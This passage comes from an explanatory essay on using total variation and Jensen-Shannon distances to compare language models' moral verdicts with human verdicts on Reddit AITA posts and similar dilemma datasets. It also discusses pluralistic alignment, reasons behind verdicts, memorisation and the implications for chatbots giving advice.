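The question marks are there because the paper gives GPT-4's shares of NAH and ESH as 0.06% and 0.05%, which leaves 12% of its verdicts unaccounted for. These figures are probably fractions with a percentage sign added by mistake, but the text describes GPT-4 as using these verdicts much less than Reddit does, which counts against that reading.

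Pooled TVD can understate how often a model disagrees with the official verdict on individual posts. Claude Haiku's pooled TVD is at least 0.105, so the model must disagree with the verdict on at least 10.5% of posts. But with the same verdict shares, it could disagree on as many as 37% if Reddit had judged NTA every post where the model faulted the poster.

The paper's agreement scores do not narrow the range. Sachdeva and van Nuenen use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance and negative for anything worse. Alpha with Reddit is 0.34 for GPT-4, the highest of the seven models, and −0.52 for Mistral 7B. Given the shares in the table, alpha for unordered labels could not go below about −0.38 even if Mistral 7B and Reddit disagreed on every post, so the calculation apparently treated the verdicts as numbers or as steps on a scale. If so, the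 disagreement rates can't be recovered from alpha, and the rankings based on it are doubtful too.

One could compute the total variation distance for each dilemma from the underlying data. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 476,183 comments with a verdict, about 44 per post. They ran each model three times on each post, except GPT-4, which they ran twice. With at most three answers per model on each post, the noise floor would be high.

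They do make one comparison with the full spread of comments. The more of the seven models that answered NTA on a post, the larger the share of commenters who said NTA, and the same was true of YTA. From this they conclude that a group of models approximates the community's consensus. The pattern suggests that disagreement among models helps predict disagreement among people, but it does not show that the two are the same size. If four of seven models said NTA on posts where 80% of commenters did, and six of seven on posts where 90% did, the shares would rise together, but the TVD would still be 0.23 on the first group of posts.

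### Leniency

The direction of the gap has received more attention than its size. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) tested five models on 847 AITA posts and found them systematically more lenient than people. Translating the posts into another language also changed the models' verdicts. The difference in leniency between models and people is a lower limit on the total variation distance, but it doesn't give the distance itself.

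In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), 12 of 13 models were more lenient than people on AITA, and all 13 were on a second dataset, CMoral. The gaps ranged from 2 percentage points for a Gemini model to 39 for a Nemotron model, so the mean TVD must be at least 0.02 for the first and 0.39 for the second. The 0.02 minimum is not very informative, because a model can fault the poster at almost the same rate as people do and still disagree with them about which posters are at fault. Models were also more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English, by 1.1 to 10.6 points (95% interval).

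Some models are harsher than Reddit. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's published figures, Reddit faults the poster (YTA or ESH) in about 19% of its official verdicts. Claude Haiku does so in at most 13% and PaLM 2 Bison in at most 12%, but GPT-3.5, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B do so in roughly 40%, and Llama 2 7B in 84%. The harsh models are all old, and most are small. The studies that found near-universal leniency are more recent, so the difference may reflect changes in how companies train models, though the prompts and posts also differed.

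### Indecision over a kidney

In AITA data, a divided community usually consists of people who each took a side. A person can also be undecided, and a study of organ allocation measured indecision separately. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how several prominent models and people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in traits such as age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits, according to Penn State's article about the work, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026). The human choices came from earlier studies with hundreds of participants. Dickerson and colleagues presented their results in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

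Some versions included flipping a coin as an option. People often chose it, while models almost always picked a patient. The models also tended to base their choice on one trait, such as drinking, whereas people balanced several. Fine-tuning on a few examples often improved both the models' choices and their use of the coin flip.

A distance here would need three labels: first patient, second patient and coin flip. The TVD would be at least the difference between how often people and a model flipped the coin. If 20% of people did so on one comparison and the model never did, that minimum would be 0.20. The reported findings do not include the shares needed to calculate the exact distance. Since the human data come from published studies, researchers could compute it by collecting new answers from models.

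Keeping the coin flip as a separate label avoids the problem with ties in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. If a community splits evenly between the two patients and a model flips the coin every time, the TVD is 1. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient would reduce it to 0.

### Distances between other things

A JSD in a paper about moral judgement may compare two sets of model answers rather than a model's verdicts with people's. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tested 32 open models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. The JSDs they report, 0.049 and 0.071, compare the models' answers with and without dropout, which randomly disables part of a model's internal calculation while it answers.

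Their comparison with people uses a different distance. For each of nine traits, such as age or species, they estimated how much the trait changes a character's chance of being spared, both for people and for the model. The distance is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. At the higher dropout rate, this distance fell for 24 of the 32 models. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 0.703 to 0.550. Total variation distance cannot be calculated from these figures, because two groups can give a trait the same average weight and still choose differently in individual cases.

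*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports an average JSD of 0.71 between models and people. That would be very high for verdicts, but the study compared stages of moral reasoning, on a psychological scale that runs from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to following universal principles (stage 6). Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' responses, roughly the reverse of the human pattern. The 0.71 can't be a divergence in nats, which has a maximum of 0.693. If it is a divergence in bits or the square root of a divergence, the average TVD must be at least 0.50.

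*Agreement Is Not Alignment* also compares the reasons that people and models give. It uses the mean absolute deviation, which is the absolute difference between the two groups' shares, averaged across the categories of reason. If each group's shares sum to one, the TVD is the mean absolute deviation multiplied by half the number of categories. With five categories, a deviation of 0.10 would give a TVD of 0.25. For verdicts, the study reports only agreement with the majority, so a distance cannot be calculated from its results.

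### Newer models

Russo and colleagues tested ten models released between early 2024 and January 2025, and the models in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* are from the same period or slightly earlier. A search in October 2026 found no TVD or JSD figure comparing people's verdicts on moral dilemmas with those of any model released in 2026, though one may exist.

The closest evidence on later models does not show whether the distances in the Moral Dilemma Dataset would be smaller today. Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-5's estimates of people's moral ratings with the real ones, and Huang tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, for biases towards particular answers. Newer models may predict the majority's view more accurately, but at a low temperature this could lower the mean TVD only to about 0.25, the score for always giving the majority's answer, unless their answers also became more varied.

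## What a small distance does and does not show about a model

A distance measures disagreement that majority scoring misses. If a community splits 60–40 between NTA and YTA, a model that always answers NTA scores perfectly on majority agreement but has a TVD of 0.40.

If a model's distance from human judgements is small on every dilemma, its judgements must be split where people disagree and mostly the same where people agree. That is useful to know, but matching people in this way is only one of several things they might want from a model on contested questions.

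### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to reflect the variety of human values.

A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen group of people does. TVD and JSD measure how far a model is from this.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Long chatbot replies typically include a few perspectives already, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

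Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully adopts a perspective on request, such as that of a culture, a school of philosophy or someone who puts honesty first.

A model can do well on either of the last two and still be far from a community's verdicts. On the 60–40 dilemma, one model might set out both sides fairly but always choose YTA when the study requires a verdict. Another might judge the dilemma as a utilitarian or a Kantian would when the user requests it, but always answer YTA otherwise. Both have a TVD of 0.60. A model that samples its verdicts 60–40 has a TVD of 0, but each reply contains only one of the two views, and the score is no evidence that the model could adopt a perspective on request.

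These abilities need their own tests. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) suggests two scores for the range of views in a reply. Coverage is the share of the views people support that the reply includes, and validity is the share of the reply's views that people support. If people support four views and a reply gives three, two of them supported, its coverage is 0.50 and its validity 0.67. Without the validity score, a model could score well by listing every view it could invent.

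To test whether a model can be steered towards a group of people, Wu and Bodhwani measure the distance between the model's answers and the group's, with and without an instruction to answer as that group. If the TVD falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the instruction helped. If it rises, the instruction moved the model's answers away from the group's, perhaps because the model followed a stereotype.

### Different reasons for the same verdict

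Two people can both blame the person who wrote a post, one because she broke a promise and the other because she was rude. A distance between verdicts does not capture this difference in reasons.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* tested whether models that reach the same verdicts as people also give the same reasons. It used 500 short scenarios from the existing ETHICS collection, 100 from each of five areas: everyday morality, duties, justice, overall welfare and virtues. Three people from a pool of five judged each scenario, as did seven models. In the first three areas, they also chose reasons from a fixed list.

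The three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority's judgement on 88.3% to 88.9% of the scenarios. The table shows how well the reasons matched.

| Reasons compared | Among people | Among leading models | Between people and all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality: principles | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Duties: principles | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
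| Duties: assessment of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Justice: main reason | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

For principles, where people could choose several, the figure is the number that two judges both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. In the other rows, it is how often two judges gave the same single reason.

The figures in the last column are only 0.03 to 0.10 below those among people, though they look low. Much of the mismatch is therefore the ordinary disagreement about reasons that people also have with each other.

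The stronger evidence is that models differ from people in a consistent direction. In one scenario, a driver says he doesn't have to pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. The people and the models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the duty scenarios, people's most common assessment was "irrelevant", at 37.9%, and the leading models' was "morally wrong", at 57.0%. Since no assessment was more common among people than "irrelevant", they chose "morally wrong" at most 37.9% of the time, so the TVD between the two distributions of reasons is at least 0.19.

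Agreement on verdicts also failed to predict agreement on reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the majority almost equally often, but Gemini's reasons were much further from people's. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar result for decisions in organisations. In one domain, models had similar accuracy but very different scores for how well their decision process matched an organisation's values.

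*Agreement Is Not Alignment* doesn't show how often a model with a small TVD gives different reasons from people, and its annotators shared a broadly Central European background. Even so, a small TVD can't establish that a model and people have the same reasons, because a distribution of verdicts contains no information about reasons.

A small distance does not show that a model's verdicts rest on the same reasons as people's, and how much this matters depends on the use. The reasons aren't needed if the goal is only to know how a forum would split, but they matter to anyone who relies on a model in unfamiliar disputes. For example, a model that bases its verdicts on rudeness where people base theirs on broken promises will disagree with them about a polite betrayal. Researchers can also collect reasons and compute a second distance for them, though the reasons a model states may not be what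 produced its verdict.

### Predicting a community and judging well

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare predicting moral verdicts with predicting how people answer mathematical questions. A program that predicted people's mathematical answers perfectly would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so its success would not show that it understood mathematics. They say that studies using AITA verdicts as a gold standard confuse prediction with moral reasoning.

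In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) go further and deny that a crowd's judgements can supply a correct answer in most complex cases. They argue that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems. Turning many judgements into one requires a rule for combining them, different rules give different results, and the combined view may contradict itself. Of the 69 papers they surveyed that evaluate the moral competence of language models, 52 compared the models' judgements with some reference standard, while only ten checked whether the verdicts were reasonable.

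Suppose three commenters agree that a poster who missed a wedding is at fault only if she knew the date and could afford to go. One thinks both are true, one thinks she knew but couldn't afford it, and one thinks she could afford it but didn't know. Two of the three believe she knew and two believe she could afford it, but two say she is not at fault.

A distribution avoids part of this problem because it records that two commenters said NTA and one said YTA, instead of assigning the group a single view. A distance between distributions is therefore easier to defend as a measure than agreement with the majority.

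It still isn't a measure of competence. Snoswell and colleagues would instead look for four qualities in a model:

- its verdicts fall within an acceptable range;
- it can justify them with adequate reasons;
- it treats morally similar cases alike;
- its mistakes are reasonable ones.

A small distance is weak evidence of the first and no evidence of the others. It can conflict with consistency, since a model that samples its verdicts 60–40 can give different verdicts on identical cases. On a dilemma that divides people, a model that always gives the same well-argued verdict could be the better judge despite its larger TVD.

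Someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and the human distribution helps with that decision. A verdict that 40% of people give is hard to dismiss as unreasonable without an argument, although popularity alone doesn't make it reasonable.

### One forum

A small distance from AITA shows only that a model's judgements are close to those of the people who comment there. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) describes Reddit data in general as a biased sample of mainly young men in North America.

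Testing a model on several datasets may add less variety than it seems to. Of the 45 datasets that Clausen and colleagues reviewed, 27 share material with other datasets or use them as examples. Most of these draw on *Scruples*, ETHICS or Social-Chem-101, all of which use material from Reddit.

Opposite errors can cancel between groups of people, as they can between dilemmas. In an invented example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of a second group of the same size choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second has a TVD of 0 for the whole population, but 0.60 for each group.

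Researchers can answer much of this objection by reporting exactly which community the distance refers to and repeating the measurement with other communities. Wording also matters, and Clausen and colleagues suggest writing of a model's "agreement" with people rather than its "accuracy", a word that implies people's judgements are the moral truth.

Even if the human sample were more representative, a small distance would not show that a model's judgements are morally right. If 90% of a population approved of a cruel practice, a model with a distance of 0 would approve of it 90% of the time, and a model that always condemned it would have a TVD of 0.90. Sorensen and colleagues list this problem as a limitation of distributional pluralism and suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers. In this example, that restriction would improve the model's advice even though it would increase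 the distance from the human distribution.

### Memorised threads

AITA threads are public, so a model may have been trained on a dilemma and its verdicts. In that case, a small distance might show that the model has memorised the thread, not that it can predict how people would react to a new conflict. The risk is common in this field, since 66 of the 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* used fixed sets of cases.

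The effect depends on what the model has memorized. A model that has memorized only the official verdict and repeats it is still at least 0.40 from a community that splits 60–40. Memorizing verdicts greatly improves majority scores but produces a small distance only on lopsided posts. To get a small distance on a divided post, the model would have to have memorized roughly how the comments split.

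In one experiment, Kilov and colleagues gave six models 12 dilemmas from published research. In a second, they used 12 new dilemmas based on unpublished stories. Nearly 600 people in each experiment compared pairs of responses without seeing a score or a correct answer. With the published dilemmas, four of the models did better than non-expert humans at identifying what was morally relevant, and none did worse. With the new dilemmas, three did worse and none did better.

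Memorisation could explain the change, but Kilov and colleagues had also removed morally loaded language from the new dilemmas, which made the relevant features harder to spot. These data can't separate the two explanations.

A more direct test would compare a model's mean TVD on AITA posts from before and after its training cutoff. The two sets would need similar topics, levels of consensus and numbers of comments. A clearly larger distance on the later posts would suggest memorisation. Rewriting old posts, as Russo and colleagues did, makes them harder to recognise, but a model might still remember the story.

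### What a match means for someone seeking advice

Suppose two people describe the same conflict to a chatbot, and a community would split 60–40 on it. The table compares three chatbots.

| Chatbot | What the two users hear | TVD from the community |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers NTA | Both hear NTA | 0.40 |
| Samples its verdict 60–40 | Opposite verdicts 48% of the time | 0 |
| Reports the 60–40 split | Both hear about the split | 0, 0.40 or 1, depending on the scoring |

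The second chatbot matches the community perfectly, but chance decides which advice each user gets. One user may apologise to a friend while another demands an apology, and neither knows that the chatbot could easily have said the opposite. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots often give confident but inconsistent advice, and that this advice affects users' judgements.

Sampling doesn't bring the individual user closer to the community either. A sampled verdict agrees with a randomly chosen commenter 52% of the time, whereas a verdict of NTA agrees 60% of the time. Sampling helps only across many users, because the chatbot doesn't push all of them towards the same side.

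The third chatbot keeps this benefit without leaving the answer to chance. It might tell both users that about 60% of commenters would side with them and 40% would blame them, then give the main reasons on each side. A list of arguments alone could make a 95–5 dilemma look evenly balanced, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each answer. But the quality of the reply depends on how accurately the chatbot estimates the split.

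The third chatbot's TVD can range from 0 to 1, depending on how a study scores its reply. If the study treats the stated percentages as the model distribution, the TVD is 0. If the study requires a single verdict and the chatbot always chooses the more common one, the TVD is 0.40. If the study labels the reply "no verdict", the TVD is 1, even though this is probably the most helpful reply of the three.

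### Appropriate uses

A distance is a good way to describe the gap between a model and a named community. Researchers can also use it to compare models, as long as they test them all the same way.

Simulating a population is another good use. The randomness that harms someone seeking advice is necessary here. If 40% of the real population would say YTA, a researcher testing a survey on 1,000 simulated people needs about 400 of them to say it. But a small overall distance isn't enough if the researcher wants to compare groups or find rare opinions. In another example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers in the proportions 70–20–10 and a model chooses them in the proportions 70–30–0. The TVD is only 0.10, but nobody in the simulated survey would give the third answer. The JSD is 0.057 bits, of which 0.05 comes from the missing answer.

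A distance alone can't establish a model's moral quality. That would also require evidence about the model's reasons, its consistency and whether its verdicts are acceptable.

A small distance is also a risky target for training a chatbot that gives advice. Training could reduce the distance by making the model's verdicts more random, since a model that picks between two verdicts by coin flip has a total variation distance of only 0.05 from a community that splits 55–45. Training could also teach the model to repeat common prejudices as often as people express them.

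The ordinary training that turns a model into an assistant tends to increase its distance from human answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared older models' answers to opinion questions with Americans' answers, before and after this training. The Jensen-Shannon distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. Undoing the training would probably reduce the distance, but it would also make the models worse at following instructions.

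Developers could instead train a chatbot to state the community's split accurately, so it would not have to give different users different verdicts. When each dilemma has only a few human judgements, cross-entropy would be a safer training score than TVD.
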